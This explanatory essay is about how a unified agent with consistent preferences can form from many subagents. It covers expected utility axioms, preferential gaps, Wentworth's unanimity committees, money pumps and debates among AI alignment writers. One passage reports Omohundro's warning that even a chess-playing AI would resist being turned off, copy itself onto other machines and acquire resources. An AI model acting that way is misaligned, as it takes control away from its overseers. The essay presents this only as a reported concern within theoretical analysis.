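# How a Unified Agent Can Form from Many Simpler Ones

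## What makes a system one agent

In decision theory, economics and much of the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent pursues one set of goals using one set of beliefs. Textbooks usually start from this definition. But many systems that people call agents don't appear so unified on the inside. A company consists of employees who want different things, a market consists of traders, and a person has conflicting motives, according to several accounts in psychology. How can a system with one consistent set of goals form from many parts that each make a small share of the decisions?

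Theorists who ask what makes a system one agent treat its unity as something to explain. They call a part of the system a subagent if it can be described as having its own preferences. The term can cover both a company's employees and a person's motives. An employee is a physical part of the company, but a motive may be only a convenient way of describing what the person does. An argument that works for employees, who can sign contracts or quit, may therefore not work for motives.

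Consistent parts can form an inconsistent whole. Suppose that three founders, Ana, Ben and Carla, have to choose a city for their company. Ana ranks Athens first, then Bergen, then Cork. Ben's order is Bergen, Cork, Athens, and Carla's is Cork, Athens, Bergen. If they vote on the cities two at a time, Athens beats Bergen, Bergen beats Cork, and Cork beats Athens, each by two votes to one, so the company's preferences form a cycle. If the company prefers one city to another only when all three founders agree, there is no cycle, but this leaves every pair of cities unranked. If each founder gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, every city gets three points, so the company ranks them equally. The founders' rankings are the same in all three cases, but only the points system gives the company the kind of preferences that the textbook agent has.

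### The preference axioms and the theorem

A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, whether the agent considers one at least as good as the other. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it considers X at least as good as Y but not Y at least as good as X, and it is indifferent between them if it considers each at least as good as the other.

The options can be sure things or lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. Lotteries matter because expected utility theory models decisions under risk or uncertainty, such as buying a lottery ticket or undergoing surgery, where the outcome depends on whether some event occurs (Moscati, *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*).

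The theory rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness.* For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A buyer who can rank any two flats, or call them equally good, has complete preferences over flats.
- *Transitivity.* If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
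- *Independence.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same. The tea drinker prefers a half chance of tea, with water otherwise, to a half chance of coffee, with water otherwise.
- *Continuity.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other one is worse. Someone holding $50 will swap it for a good enough chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, and will refuse a poor enough chance.

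The company that votes on pairs violates transitivity, and the company that waits for unanimity violates completeness.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what the axioms amount to when they hold together. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if one can attach a number u(x), a utility, to each outcome x in such a way that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. Let lottery L give outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and let lottery M give it with probability qᵢ. Then:

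L is at least as good as M if and only if Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ).

An agent that fits this description is an expected utility maximiser.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Ana's favourite, Athens, gets utility 1, and her last choice, Cork, gets 0. Bergen's utility is the chance of Athens in the lottery between Athens and Cork that she finds exactly as good as Bergen. If that chance is 70%, Bergen has utility 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a lottery exists, and independence means it can replace Bergen in any larger gamble without changing her preferences. She then prefers whichever option has the higher average utility. An even chance of Athens or Cork averages 0.5, so she prefers Bergen for certain. An even chance of Athens or Bergen averages 0.85, so she prefers it to an 80% chance of Athens with Cork otherwise, which averages 0.8.

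The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, because any other zero and any other positive unit would predict the same choices. So the theorem gives Ana and Ben each a scale, but no exchange rate between the two. The company that added up points had assumed one without saying so. Anybody who wants to build one agent out of several by adding up their utilities must get that exchange rate from somewhere else.

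The theorem concerns an agent's preferences and leaves open whether anything inside the agent computes a utility. A brain, a committee or a table of stored responses could satisfy the axioms equally well. Whether a system satisfies them depends on how we describe its options. The founders who circle from Athens to Cork to Bergen and back look inconsistent if the options are cities. If the options are whole histories of moves, we could describe the founders as consistently preferring to keep moving. With enough freedom in the description, almost any behaviour maximises something, so calling a system one agent is informative only once the options are fixed.

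### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. This is a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out. Completeness looks like the most harmless of the axioms because an agent facing two options has to do something, and indifference seems to be the only alternative to a strict preference.

A small improvement to one option distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job in Lisbon and a job in her sister's town, and cannot say that she prefers either. The Lisbon salary then rises by one dollar a year. If she was indifferent, she now prefers Lisbon to the town, by transitivity, because she prefers Lisbon with the dollar to Lisbon without it and considers Lisbon without it exactly as good as the town. If she is still as undecided as before, she had a preferential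 gap. Such gaps are limited in size, so another $20,000 a year might well make her prefer Lisbon.

Even one gap in an agent's preferences rules out a utility function. If the town had the same utility as Lisbon, Lisbon with the dollar would have a higher utility than the town, which implies a preference she does not have. If the town had a higher or lower utility than Lisbon, that would imply a preference between the original posts, which she also lacks. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that as long as the preferences contain no circles, one can still order the options so that a preferred option always comes later, and use each option's position as a "weak" utility. A preferred option then always has the higher number, but an option can have a higher number without being preferred. Several orderings work equally well, so in Wentworth's pizza example,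 pepperoni can have utility 1 and mushroom 2, or the other way round. He then treats such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences.

The companies show the same contrast. Suppose Athens offers a tax rebate that all three founders welcome but that is too small to change anyone's ranking. If the founders add up points, and the points reflect the rebate, Athens moves ahead. Under the unanimity rule, the rebate has no effect because Ben still prefers Bergen to Athens.

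This test is harder to apply to a real system. An observer cannot tell a gap from indifference by watching a single choice, because the agent may choose at random in either case, so the observer has to compare choices made with and without the improvement. A dollar may also be too small an improvement for the agent to notice, in which case the result reflects the limits of its perception more than its preferences. Or the agent may lack information or not have finished working out the comparison. Gaps of this last kind close when the agent learns or thinks more, without any pressure on its preferences.

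### Ideal agents and the agents that processes produce

The usual reason given for why a system should satisfy the axioms is a coherence argument, that is, an argument about what an ideal agent must be like. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a standard example. It opens with the fair question of why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility is popular in universities and appears in all the textbooks. Coherence arguments are generally based on the agent's own interests. The claim is that an agent that violates the axioms will in some situations end up with less, by its own standards, than it could have had.

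That conclusion does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem alone, because the theorem does not involve trades, losses or opponents. Getting from a violated axiom to a loss requires a money pump, which is a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off. Each money pump depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses during the series. Writers on AI have often treated the theorem and the money pump as a single argument, which makes it seem more mathematical than it is.

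Even a sound coherence argument would leave open what kind of agent a given process tends to produce. A developmental or selection account addresses that question. This makes it different from both uses of expected utility theory distinguished in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The normative use is an account of how people should decide, and the descriptive use, in classical economics, is an account of how they do decide. In the essay *Crystal Healing — or the Origins of Expected Utility Maximizers* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and co-authors explicitly look for "Selection Theorems rather than Coherence Theorems", and they want to know how goal-directed agents form out of material that is not yet quite an agent.

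An account of this kind needs a mechanism that removes the disadvantage. The founders who vote in circles can carry on for years if nobody charges them for moving. Their circle matters only if somebody makes offers that lose them money, and the losses then lead them to change their rule or cause the company to fail and better-organised ones to take its place. Selection pressure is any process (evolution, market competition, training, self-modification) that keeps the systems which lose less or gain more. Pressure to stop losing money need not lead to a utility function. The founders could instead agree never to reopen a decision, which would end the moves just as surely but leave the company with no consistent ranking of the cities.

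It also needs a starting state, since the same pressure affects different systems differently. A trader who charges a fee for each move can drain money from the company that votes on pairs, but not from the company that requires unanimity, which accepts a trade only if every founder gains by it. The unanimous company instead risks passing up improvements, so whether it changes depends on whether anything in its surroundings rewards gains as well as punishing losses.

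It is also an open question whether all such processes produce the same kind of agent. The essay *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* considers this question using human history ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern). People do sometimes calculate expected utility, seek power as a means to their goals and protect those goals from change. They have also followed friendships, roles, traditions and whims, and copied social patterns that plainly worked against their stated goals. The essay suggests that this may have been more common in the past. If people have since moved closer to expected utility maximisation, any intelligent mind might do the same, or this might be only one of several ways a mind can develop. Human history cannot settle which is true, since it covers one species and a set of cultures that influenced one another. The essay raises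 a similar doubt about language models, which might behave differently if people had made and shared different predictions about them.

The literature explains how unified agents form mainly through three processes: exploitation, bargaining and the revision of concepts. An agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, suffering losses or missing gains that a more consistent agent would not, and selection pressure then favours the more consistent one. Through bargaining, parts with different goals can agree on a policy, or on a way of making decisions, which then governs the whole. A system that revises its concepts has to restate its preferences in the new terms, and may find that many specific wants are instances of a few broader ones.

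*Crystal Healing* describes two pressures that can work against each other. One is to form preferences, so as not to miss gains, and the other is to avoid forming them, because each new preference might complete a cycle. The founders could face this conflict if they tire of missed opportunities and replace unanimity with majority votes on pairs of cities. The company could then choose between any two cities, but a trader could get it to switch through all three and back to the first.

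### A short history of the idea

The idea that a mind is made of many simpler parts is much older than the current debate. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave it its best-known modern form in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes intelligence as arising from the interaction of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. The recent discussion has been largely on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Its index page *Subagents* lists Jan Kulveit's December 2018 post on multi-agent minds and AI alignment, followed by Wentworth's post from August 2019.

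Wentworth came to the subject by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have, as *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) recounts. Markets are hard to exploit, so a loose reading of the coherence arguments suggests that they should be maximising some utility function. In 2019 he answered that a market of utility-maximising traders resists exploitation without being a utility maximiser itself. Its implied preferences are incomplete, because they depend on how the market reached its present state. He concluded that a group of subagents is a natural alternative to the single maximiser as a model of agency.

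*Why Not Subagents?* took back part of that conclusion, arguing that incomplete preferences can leave an agent with less than it could have had. Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors drafted *Crystal Healing* before seeing that post and reached similar ideas, which they presented as an account of how maximisers originate. So within four years the incomplete agent went from a rival of the expected utility maximiser to a possible early stage of one.

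In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed coalitional agency, the view that agents consist of cooperating and competing subagents that have subagents of their own. He wanted a theory that would hold at every scale, from the parts of a mind to people, companies and countries. Ngo doubts that a coalition of expected utility maximisers should normally become another expected utility maximiser, partly because a weighted sum of the members' utilities doesn't account for fairness between them.

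## Incomplete preferences described as a committee

The company whose founders must all agree has preferential gaps but no cycles. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argues that, conversely, any system whose preferences have gaps but no cycles can be described as a unanimity committee, a set of subagents that leaves the current state only if no member objects. This explains how a system that never wastes money by going in circles could still lack a utility function. Describing a system this way doesn't show that the subagents are real parts of it.

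### From a graph of preferences to a committee

Wentworth's example is an agent choosing pizza toppings. It prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. It has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, and keeps whichever it has.

We can draw these preferences as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, with each pizza as a point. Arrows run from cheese to each single-topping pizza, and from each of those to the pizza with both toppings. The agent prefers pizza B to pizza A if and only if a path of arrows leads from A to B, so it also prefers both toppings to cheese. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

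Wentworth calls preferences consistent if the graph is acyclic, meaning no path leads back to its starting point. A loop would expose the agent to a money pump.

Wentworth reads a missing path as a preference for keeping what one has. An indifferent agent would swap pepperoni for mushroom and back again if the swaps were free, but this agent refuses both. If it has a cheese pizza and somebody offers it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom, it would gladly take either, but its preferences don't determine which. Wentworth accepts this and says the choice depends on the system's internal structure.

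He turns the agent into a committee of two members, one that wants only pepperoni and one that wants only mushrooms. Suppose each member assigns 1 to a pizza with its topping and 0 to a pizza without it. With the pepperoni member's number first, the coordinates are (0, 0) for cheese, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. A member objects to any change that would lower its number, and the committee makes a change if nobody objects and at least one member gains.

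| Proposed change | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to pepperoni | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | accepts |
| Cheese to mushroom | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 | accepts |
| Cheese to both | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | accepts |
| Pepperoni to both | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | accepts |
| Mushroom to both | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 | accepts |
| Pepperoni to mushroom | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | refuses |
| Mushroom to pepperoni | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | refuses |

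The committee also refuses to reverse any of the five changes it accepts, since a member would lose its topping. So it makes exactly the same choices as the agent. A single member would not be enough, because it would either prefer one of pepperoni and mushroom to the other or be indifferent and swap them freely.

### How many members the committee needs

The smallest number of members that reproduces a set of preferences is its order dimension, which is 2 for the pizza agent. Long before Wentworth's post, Dushnik and Miller's *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941) defined the dimension of an incomplete ranking as the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the comparisons it contains.

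Their members rank every option without ties. For the pizzas, one member could give cheese 0 points, mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and both 3, and the other could give cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. The two members disagree only about pepperoni and mushroom, so this committee makes the same choices as the one in the table.

The proof that such a committee always exists uses a result Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. Any incomplete ranking without cycles can be extended to a complete one, and any particular gap can be settled in either direction. So for each gap, the proof adds two members who share all the system's preferences but settle that gap in opposite ways. All the members then agree wherever the system has a preference, and for each gap at least two disagree. A finite set of options has finitely many gaps, so a finite committee is enough. With infinitely many options, the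 committee may have to be infinite.

A committee with two members per gap is usually larger than necessary. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, in *Dimension of a partially ordered set*, gives a better limit, due to T. Hiraguchi. The dimension is never greater than the size of the largest set of options among which the system has no preferences.

Some preferences do need many members. Suppose a menu has six pizzas, each with one or two of the toppings pepperoni, mushroom and olives, and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the other's toppings and one more. Some member must then veto switching from pepperoni to mushroom-and-olive, and some member must veto switching from mushroom to pepperoni-and-olive. The same member can't cast both vetoes, because it would have to rank pepperoni above mushroom-and-olive and mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive. No member can rank a pizza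 lower for having an extra topping, so it would also have to rank mushroom-and-olive at least as high as mushroom, and pepperoni-and-olive at least as high as pepperoni. Pepperoni would then rank above itself. By the same reasoning, neither of these two members can veto switching from olives to pepperoni-and-mushroom, so the committee needs a third.

Dushnik and Miller used this construction to show that every dimension, or minimum committee size, is possible. If there are ten toppings and the menu has only the pizzas with one topping or all but one, there are twenty pizzas and the committee needs ten members. If the menu includes all 1,024 combinations, ten members are still enough, one for each topping. A small committee therefore works when the preferences depend on a few features of the options. This matters for anyone who hopes to find the members inside a brain, because a brain can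 be in so many states that it could not hold a committee with half that many members.

### Path dependence and hidden state

A system's preferences may depend on how it reached its present state. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. A graph with one point for each city would have arrows in both directions between New York and Boston, as if the traveller were willing to go back and forth forever.

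The traveller's origin is a hidden state, an internal variable that affects the choice but isn't one of the options. Wentworth's solution is to split a state whenever later preferences depend on the route to it. Splitting both cities by origin gives one arrow from "Boston via Washington" to "New York via Washington" and another from "New York via Philadelphia" to "Boston via Philadelphia", so the arrows no longer form a loop. Nobody can offer to exchange "New York via Washington" for "New York via Philadelphia", so the traveller has no preference between them and stays in whichever state applies. This turns path dependence into a case of incomplete preferences, which a committee can represent.

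Splitting states can also make wasteful choices look consistent, just as redescribing the options could. If we count Athens after three paid moves as a different state from Athens at the start, the founders' votes on pairs of cities no longer form a loop, even though the company has still paid for the moves. Wentworth guards against this by counting anything one could offer in a trade as part of the visible options, and only the variables involved in making the decision as hidden. But no one can trade past moves, so this rule doesn't settle the founders' case. We would also need evidence that the company keeps track of its moves and uses that record in its decisions. A company has such a hidden state if it remembers having been in Athens and refuses to repeat the loop for that reason.

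### A market without a single utility function

Wentworth's main example of hidden state is the distribution of wealth among traders in a financial market. Suppose Dora keeps three-quarters of her wealth in bonds and a quarter in shares, Emil does the reverse, and bonds and shares cost $1 each. If Dora has $60 and Emil has $40, together they hold 55 bonds and 45 shares. If Dora has $40 and Emil has $60, they hold 45 bonds and 55 shares. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so the pair could have afforded the same holdings. A maximiser of one utility function over the total holdings would have chosen the same holdings both times, unless it was indifferent between the two.

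An outsider can trade with this market without seeing its hidden state. Someone who offers $5,000 for five shares may get them from any of the traders who own some, and the traders can divide the money in many ways. The market accepts if at least one way of supplying the shares and dividing the money leaves no trader worse off. But the traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions.

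Not every market behaves like this. If Dora and Emil both kept half their wealth in bonds, moving money from one to the other would not change their combined holdings. *Why Subagents?* claims more broadly that a market in general has no utility function, and says that economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* had searched the economics literature with a colleague and found no general proof. The closest result they found was a paper proving that a market's utility function could not have a certain restricted form. A bounty for better results had also produced nothing.

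The same commenter was 90% sure that economists use "representative agent" for a different idea, that a market's overall preferences resemble those of a typical individual. The commenter relied on the search, Wikipedia and ChatGPT, so this is weak evidence about the term. The failure to find a proof is more informative, though it doesn't make the claim false. Dora and Emil show that the claim holds for some markets, but it is uncertain how many.

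### Whether the members exist

The traders in a market exist whether or not anyone describes the market as a committee. For a person, the argument starts from behaviour and constructs a committee that would behave the same way. Wentworth hypothesises that people's choices approximate those of such a committee, and sees this as theoretical support for the idea that people contain negotiating subagents. But the same committee could be constructed for a person who contained no subagents.

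The traveller example shows how artificial the members can be. In one possible committee, one member ranks both cities via Philadelphia above both cities via Washington, and another does the opposite. Both agree with the traveller about which city is better for each origin. Together they approve exactly the changes the traveller wants, but they rank outcomes mainly by where the traveller came from, which the traveller may not care about at all.

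The choices also don't determine who is on the committee. In the pizza committee with 0s and 1s, the pepperoni lover doesn't care about mushrooms, but in the committee with complete rankings, the member who puts pepperoni above mushroom also prefers mushroom to plain cheese. Adding a third member who sums the other two members' points wouldn't change any choices, because it would object only when at least one of them did. A committee may not even be necessary. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley restates Wentworth's policy as trading only for an option that one strictly prefers to the current one. A system with a stored list of preferences could follow that rule without any parts that want things.

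This matters when we draw further conclusions from the description. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B because it hasn't had time to compare them. Someone offers to swap its A for B plus a dollar, and then to swap B for A plus another dollar. A committee with one member strongly attached to A and another to B would refuse both swaps, but an agent that hasn't finished thinking might accept both and end up with A and two dollars. Real members could also make contracts with one another, which Wentworth later argued would fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, but members who exist only in the description can't.

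Another worry is that the theorem's description fits everything and is therefore uninformative. Wentworth replies that ruling out cycles is a serious restriction, and compares it to the fact that moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy by every route, which isn't true of most fields one could write down. This answers the worry for unanimity committees, but not for groups of subagents in general, since majority votes can produce a cycle, as the founders' did.

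*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that a looser description covers a much wider range of preferences. Preferences over lotteries can be represented by coalitions of utility functions if they satisfy the independence axiom and the agent considers each lottery at least as good as itself. They need not be complete, continuous or even transitive. So the restriction on preferences comes more from the unanimity rule than from the presence of several subagents, and Wentworth agrees that the way the subagents interact matters most.

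Wentworth argues from evolution that the committee's members are real parts of the organism. If an organism works like a unanimity committee, a mutation that changes what one member wants produces another unanimity committee, which still avoids cycles. An organism built differently avoids cycles only if its choices happen to fit together, and a small change can easily spoil the fit. Evolution could therefore explore many committees without passing through wasteful designs. Wentworth conjectures that organisms generally won't evolve to behave like committees unless they are built like committees.

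A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose an organism ranks 100 options from worst to best, but stores the ranking as 4,950 separate choices between pairs. A mutation that reverses one of these choices creates a cycle unless the two options are neighbours in the ranking. Only 99 pairs are neighbours, so 98% of such mutations would create a cycle. If the organism instead stored a score for each option and compared scores, changing a score could not create a cycle.

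But one list of scores has the same protection as several, so although the calculation favours storing values over storing separate choices, it gives no reason to expect more than one subagent. Several lists of scores with a rule for comparing them would still not be several agents if none of the lists came with its own beliefs or plans. The conjecture is also untested. Wentworth has said that the real test will be empirical, and mentions looking for subagents in bacteria and trained neural networks.

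### Committees that face uncertainty

Wentworth's result covers deterministic preferences, which concern options whose outcomes are certain. He left open the case where outcomes are uncertain, but guessed that a system that wastes nothing would again be equivalent to a committee, even if its preferences depend on its path. He also guessed that the members would be Bayesian utility maximisers, who update probabilities on evidence and maximise expected utility.

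With lotteries, the size of each member's utilities matters as well as their order. The two pizza committees make the same choices when outcomes are certain, but they can differ on a gamble. Suppose each has pepperoni and can swap it for a 60% chance of both toppings and a 40% chance of mushroom alone. The pepperoni lover whose utilities are only 0s and 1s has 1 now and would average 0.6, so it vetoes the swap. In the committee with complete rankings, the member who prefers pepperoni to mushroom has 2 now and would average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. The other member would go from 1 to 2.6, so both accept.

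Economists had worked on this problem before Wentworth's post. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that allows options the agent can't compare. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then showed that preferences over lotteries that satisfy the other standard axioms have a representation by a set U of utility functions. Their proof covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones. In the notation used above for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem:

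L is at least as good as M if and only if Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ) for every u in U.

This is a unanimity committee whose members are expected utility maximisers. They all use the same probabilities because the lotteries' probabilities are known. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* comes closer to Wentworth's guess by letting the members' probabilities vary too. It drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which results in a committee whose members may value an outcome differently depending on the state of the world. At least one member has a utility function that is separate from its probability distribution. To make this true of every member, Nau has to strengthen another axiom, which concerns how far the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world.

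A gap can therefore come from beliefs or from tastes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) makes this distinction precise. The woman choosing between Lisbon and her sister's town may be unsure how likely the Lisbon job is to last. The members of her committee would then have the same utilities but different probabilities, and news about the employer might bring them into agreement. If she can't decide how much a higher salary is worth compared with seeing her sister, the members have the same probabilities but different utilities, and the news may not help.

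It is still disputed how agents with incomplete preferences should choose when they are uncertain. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) presents a new puzzle for agents whose preferences are incomplete because they care about several dimensions of an outcome. He develops a theory of choice in response and asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

The theorems of Nau and of Dubra and colleagues concern a fixed set of preferences, so they support only part of Wentworth's guess, which also covers path dependence. In a market, incomplete preferences and path dependence are hard to separate. When Dora and Emil bet against each other, the result moves wealth from one to the other, which changes what the market will choose next.

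## Exploitation as a pressure on preferences

A unanimity committee never wastes money by going in circles, but its preferences still have gaps, so it isn't an expected utility maximiser. A well-known argument in the AI literature predicts that such a system won't stay as it is, because flawed preferences are expensive. It has four steps:

- *Exploitability.* If a system's preferences violate one of the axioms, somebody can offer it a money pump, and it will end up worse off by its own standards.
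- *Cost.* Each time this happens, the system has less money, energy or time for everything else it wants.
- *Removal.* Some process gets rid of whatever wastes resources. The system may repair itself, or evolution, competition or training may replace it with a less wasteful one.
- *Convergence.* The preferences that remain come closer and closer to those of an expected utility maximiser.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro seems to have been the first to apply this argument to AI. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he asked why systems as different as neural networks, theorem provers and evolutionary algorithms would all end up behaving like the rational agent of economics. He answered that a self-improving system tries to remove its own vulnerabilities, meaning the ways it could lose something or even die. Such systems would therefore converge on the same small class of architectures,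 whatever they started from. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) traced the architecture they converge on to von Neumann's work in microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) warned that, unless its designers took special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

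Omohundro had self-modification in mind, but most later versions of the argument also rely on selection from outside. The two can have different results, because a system that repairs itself judges the repair by its current preferences, while a market drives out unprofitable companies regardless of their preferences.

### A cycle that costs three dollars a round

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each time and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can start over, and after a hundred rounds the agent has lost $300. In the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's (2022) version, the trader charges only for the last swap, and the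 agent still loses money.

This is a sure loss, since the agent could have kept both A and its money by refusing every offer, but only if the agent prefers having the money to not having it. An agent that enjoys swapping and thinks a dollar is a reasonable price for it has lost nothing. The pump therefore shows that the agent can't keep its cyclic preferences, act on them and also keep its money, but not which of these it should give up.

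Foresight also helps. Suppose the agent knows that exactly three offers are coming. It can predict that it would accept the last one, so when it holds C and the trader offers B, it is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A after paying two more dollars. It prefers C, so it stops there, having paid one dollar for a move from A to C that it considers worthwhile. This reasoning works backwards from the final offer, so the agent can't use it if the trader may always make another. Gustafsson's book also contains more elaborate pumps meant to exploit agents who know all the offers in advance.

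### The gains that Atticus misses

Gaps in an agent's preferences cause a different problem. The agent loses nothing it already has, but it can miss gains. Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors describe an agent called Atticus, a committee that acts only by unanimous agreement, with one member who prefers A and another who prefers B. Atticus refuses to exchange A for B plus a dollar, or B for A plus a dollar, because one member objects to each trade. If it started with A and accepted both offers in turn, it would end up with A and two dollars, which both members prefer to A alone.

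The members can miss a gain even if Atticus receives only one offer. Suppose Atticus is equally likely to start with A and be offered B plus a dollar, or to start with B and be offered A plus a dollar. If both members use their vetoes, Atticus ends up with A half the time and B half the time. If neither does, the odds are the same, but Atticus always gets an extra dollar.

Suppose each member values its favourite option at 10, the other option at 0 and the dollar at 1. If both use their vetoes, each expects 5, and if both give them up, each expects 6. But if only one gives up its veto, it expects 0.5 and the other expects 10.5. So each member does better by keeping its veto whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had both given up their vetoes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the members need some form of agreement to get out of it.

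Wentworth and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies risks from AI, argued about whether a capable system would reach an agreement. Soares later wrote up a stylised version of the conversation. In one of its examples, a market consists of Alice and Bob, who trade peppers and mushrooms. Someone offers the market two deals. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second. Wentworth took this to show that a group of agents need not itself be an agent.

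Soares replied that intelligent traders would accept both deals, which together give Alice two extra peppers and leave Bob where he was. Alice would then give Bob one pepper, and each would be a pepper better off. Even if they couldn't trade with each other, they could agree in advance to accept a gamble. If a coin toss decides whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse, each can expect to gain $499,999.50 by agreeing to accept whichever deal comes up.

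Wentworth said this changed his mind somewhat, but pointed out that nobody would persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals over energy. He thought competing systems have an obvious reason to stop others from draining their resources, but no equally strong reason to take every gain. Soares agreed that this describes today's systems, many of which are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. They still disagreed about how much can be inferred from such systems about very capable ones. On either view, missed gains create pressure only if the parts can find and share them, which traders often can but organs can't.

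Refusing an apparent gain is sometimes reasonable. A commenter on the essay about Atticus imagines a man who, before having children, would be equally happy with any of several possible families. Once he has his children, he would refuse to exchange them for different ones, even for a reward. By his earlier preferences, he is turning down a gain. But a version of him that took the offer would give up his children for half a cent, and he has good reason not to want to become that person.

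Missed gains push a system to fill the gaps in its preferences, but Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors weigh this against the risk that a new preference will complete a cycle. That risk grows quickly with the number of options. If a system settles each pair of options by tossing a coin, the chance of creating a cycle is 25% with three options, which form three pairs, and 88% with five options, which form ten.

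A system can avoid cycles by checking each new preference against those it already has, and Szpilrajn's result shows that a gap can always be filled without creating a cycle. But a system may lack the time or memory for this checking. It may then do better to leave gaps when many traders would exploit a cycle and few offer free gains. If most offers are generous, it may do better to form preferences quickly and accept an occasional cycle.

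### Whether safety requires complete preferences

The argument leads to expected utility maximisation only if there is a money pump against every violation of the four axioms. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to give compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales describes an agent that violates continuity. It prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If A minus a penny is still better than B, the agent will pay a penny to eliminate a 10% risk of C. It will pay the same penny to eliminate a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. That may be odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so it suffers no sure loss.

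Completeness matters more, because without it there is no utility function, and because Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume it. In 2023, Elliott Thornley argued that writers on AI had often relied on a theorem that doesn't exist, one proving that any agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser can end up with something worse than it could have had. He went through the results they cited. Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, isn't about losses, and neither is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The "Dutch book" arguments are about sure losses, but only those that come from inconsistent beliefs. The complete class theorem, which shows that the policies that nothing beats are those that maximise expected utility, assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also found that Omohundro overlooked completeness in his 2007 paper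 and treated the absence of cycles as if it gave a full ranking.

One critic replied that the disagreement was about wording, since there is a theorem for agents whose preferences are complete. Thornley agreed that the theorem exists, so the dispute is about whether an agent with preferential gaps must lose out because of them.

The usual pump for completeness is called a single-souring pump because it makes one of the options slightly worse. The woman in the earlier example has a preferential gap between a job in Lisbon and one in her sister's town. She holds the Lisbon offer and can exchange it for the job in the town, which she can then exchange for the Lisbon job at a salary one dollar lower. She has no preference against either exchange, so she might make both and end up with a worse offer than she started with. In a single-sweetening pump, the last offer is the Lisbon job at a dollar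 more, and she might keep her original offer and miss the better one.

Whether she does badly in either pump depends on the rule she follows when she has no preference. Wentworth's committee trades only for something it strictly prefers. Thornley proposed never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he added the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under this rule, an agent with several utility functions compares whole sequences of trades by where they end. It rules out any sequence if another available one ends at least as well on every utility function and better on at least one, then picks freely among the rest.

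Two utility functions are enough to represent the woman's preferences. Both rank the three Lisbon jobs by salary, but one puts the town above all of them and the other puts it below all of them.

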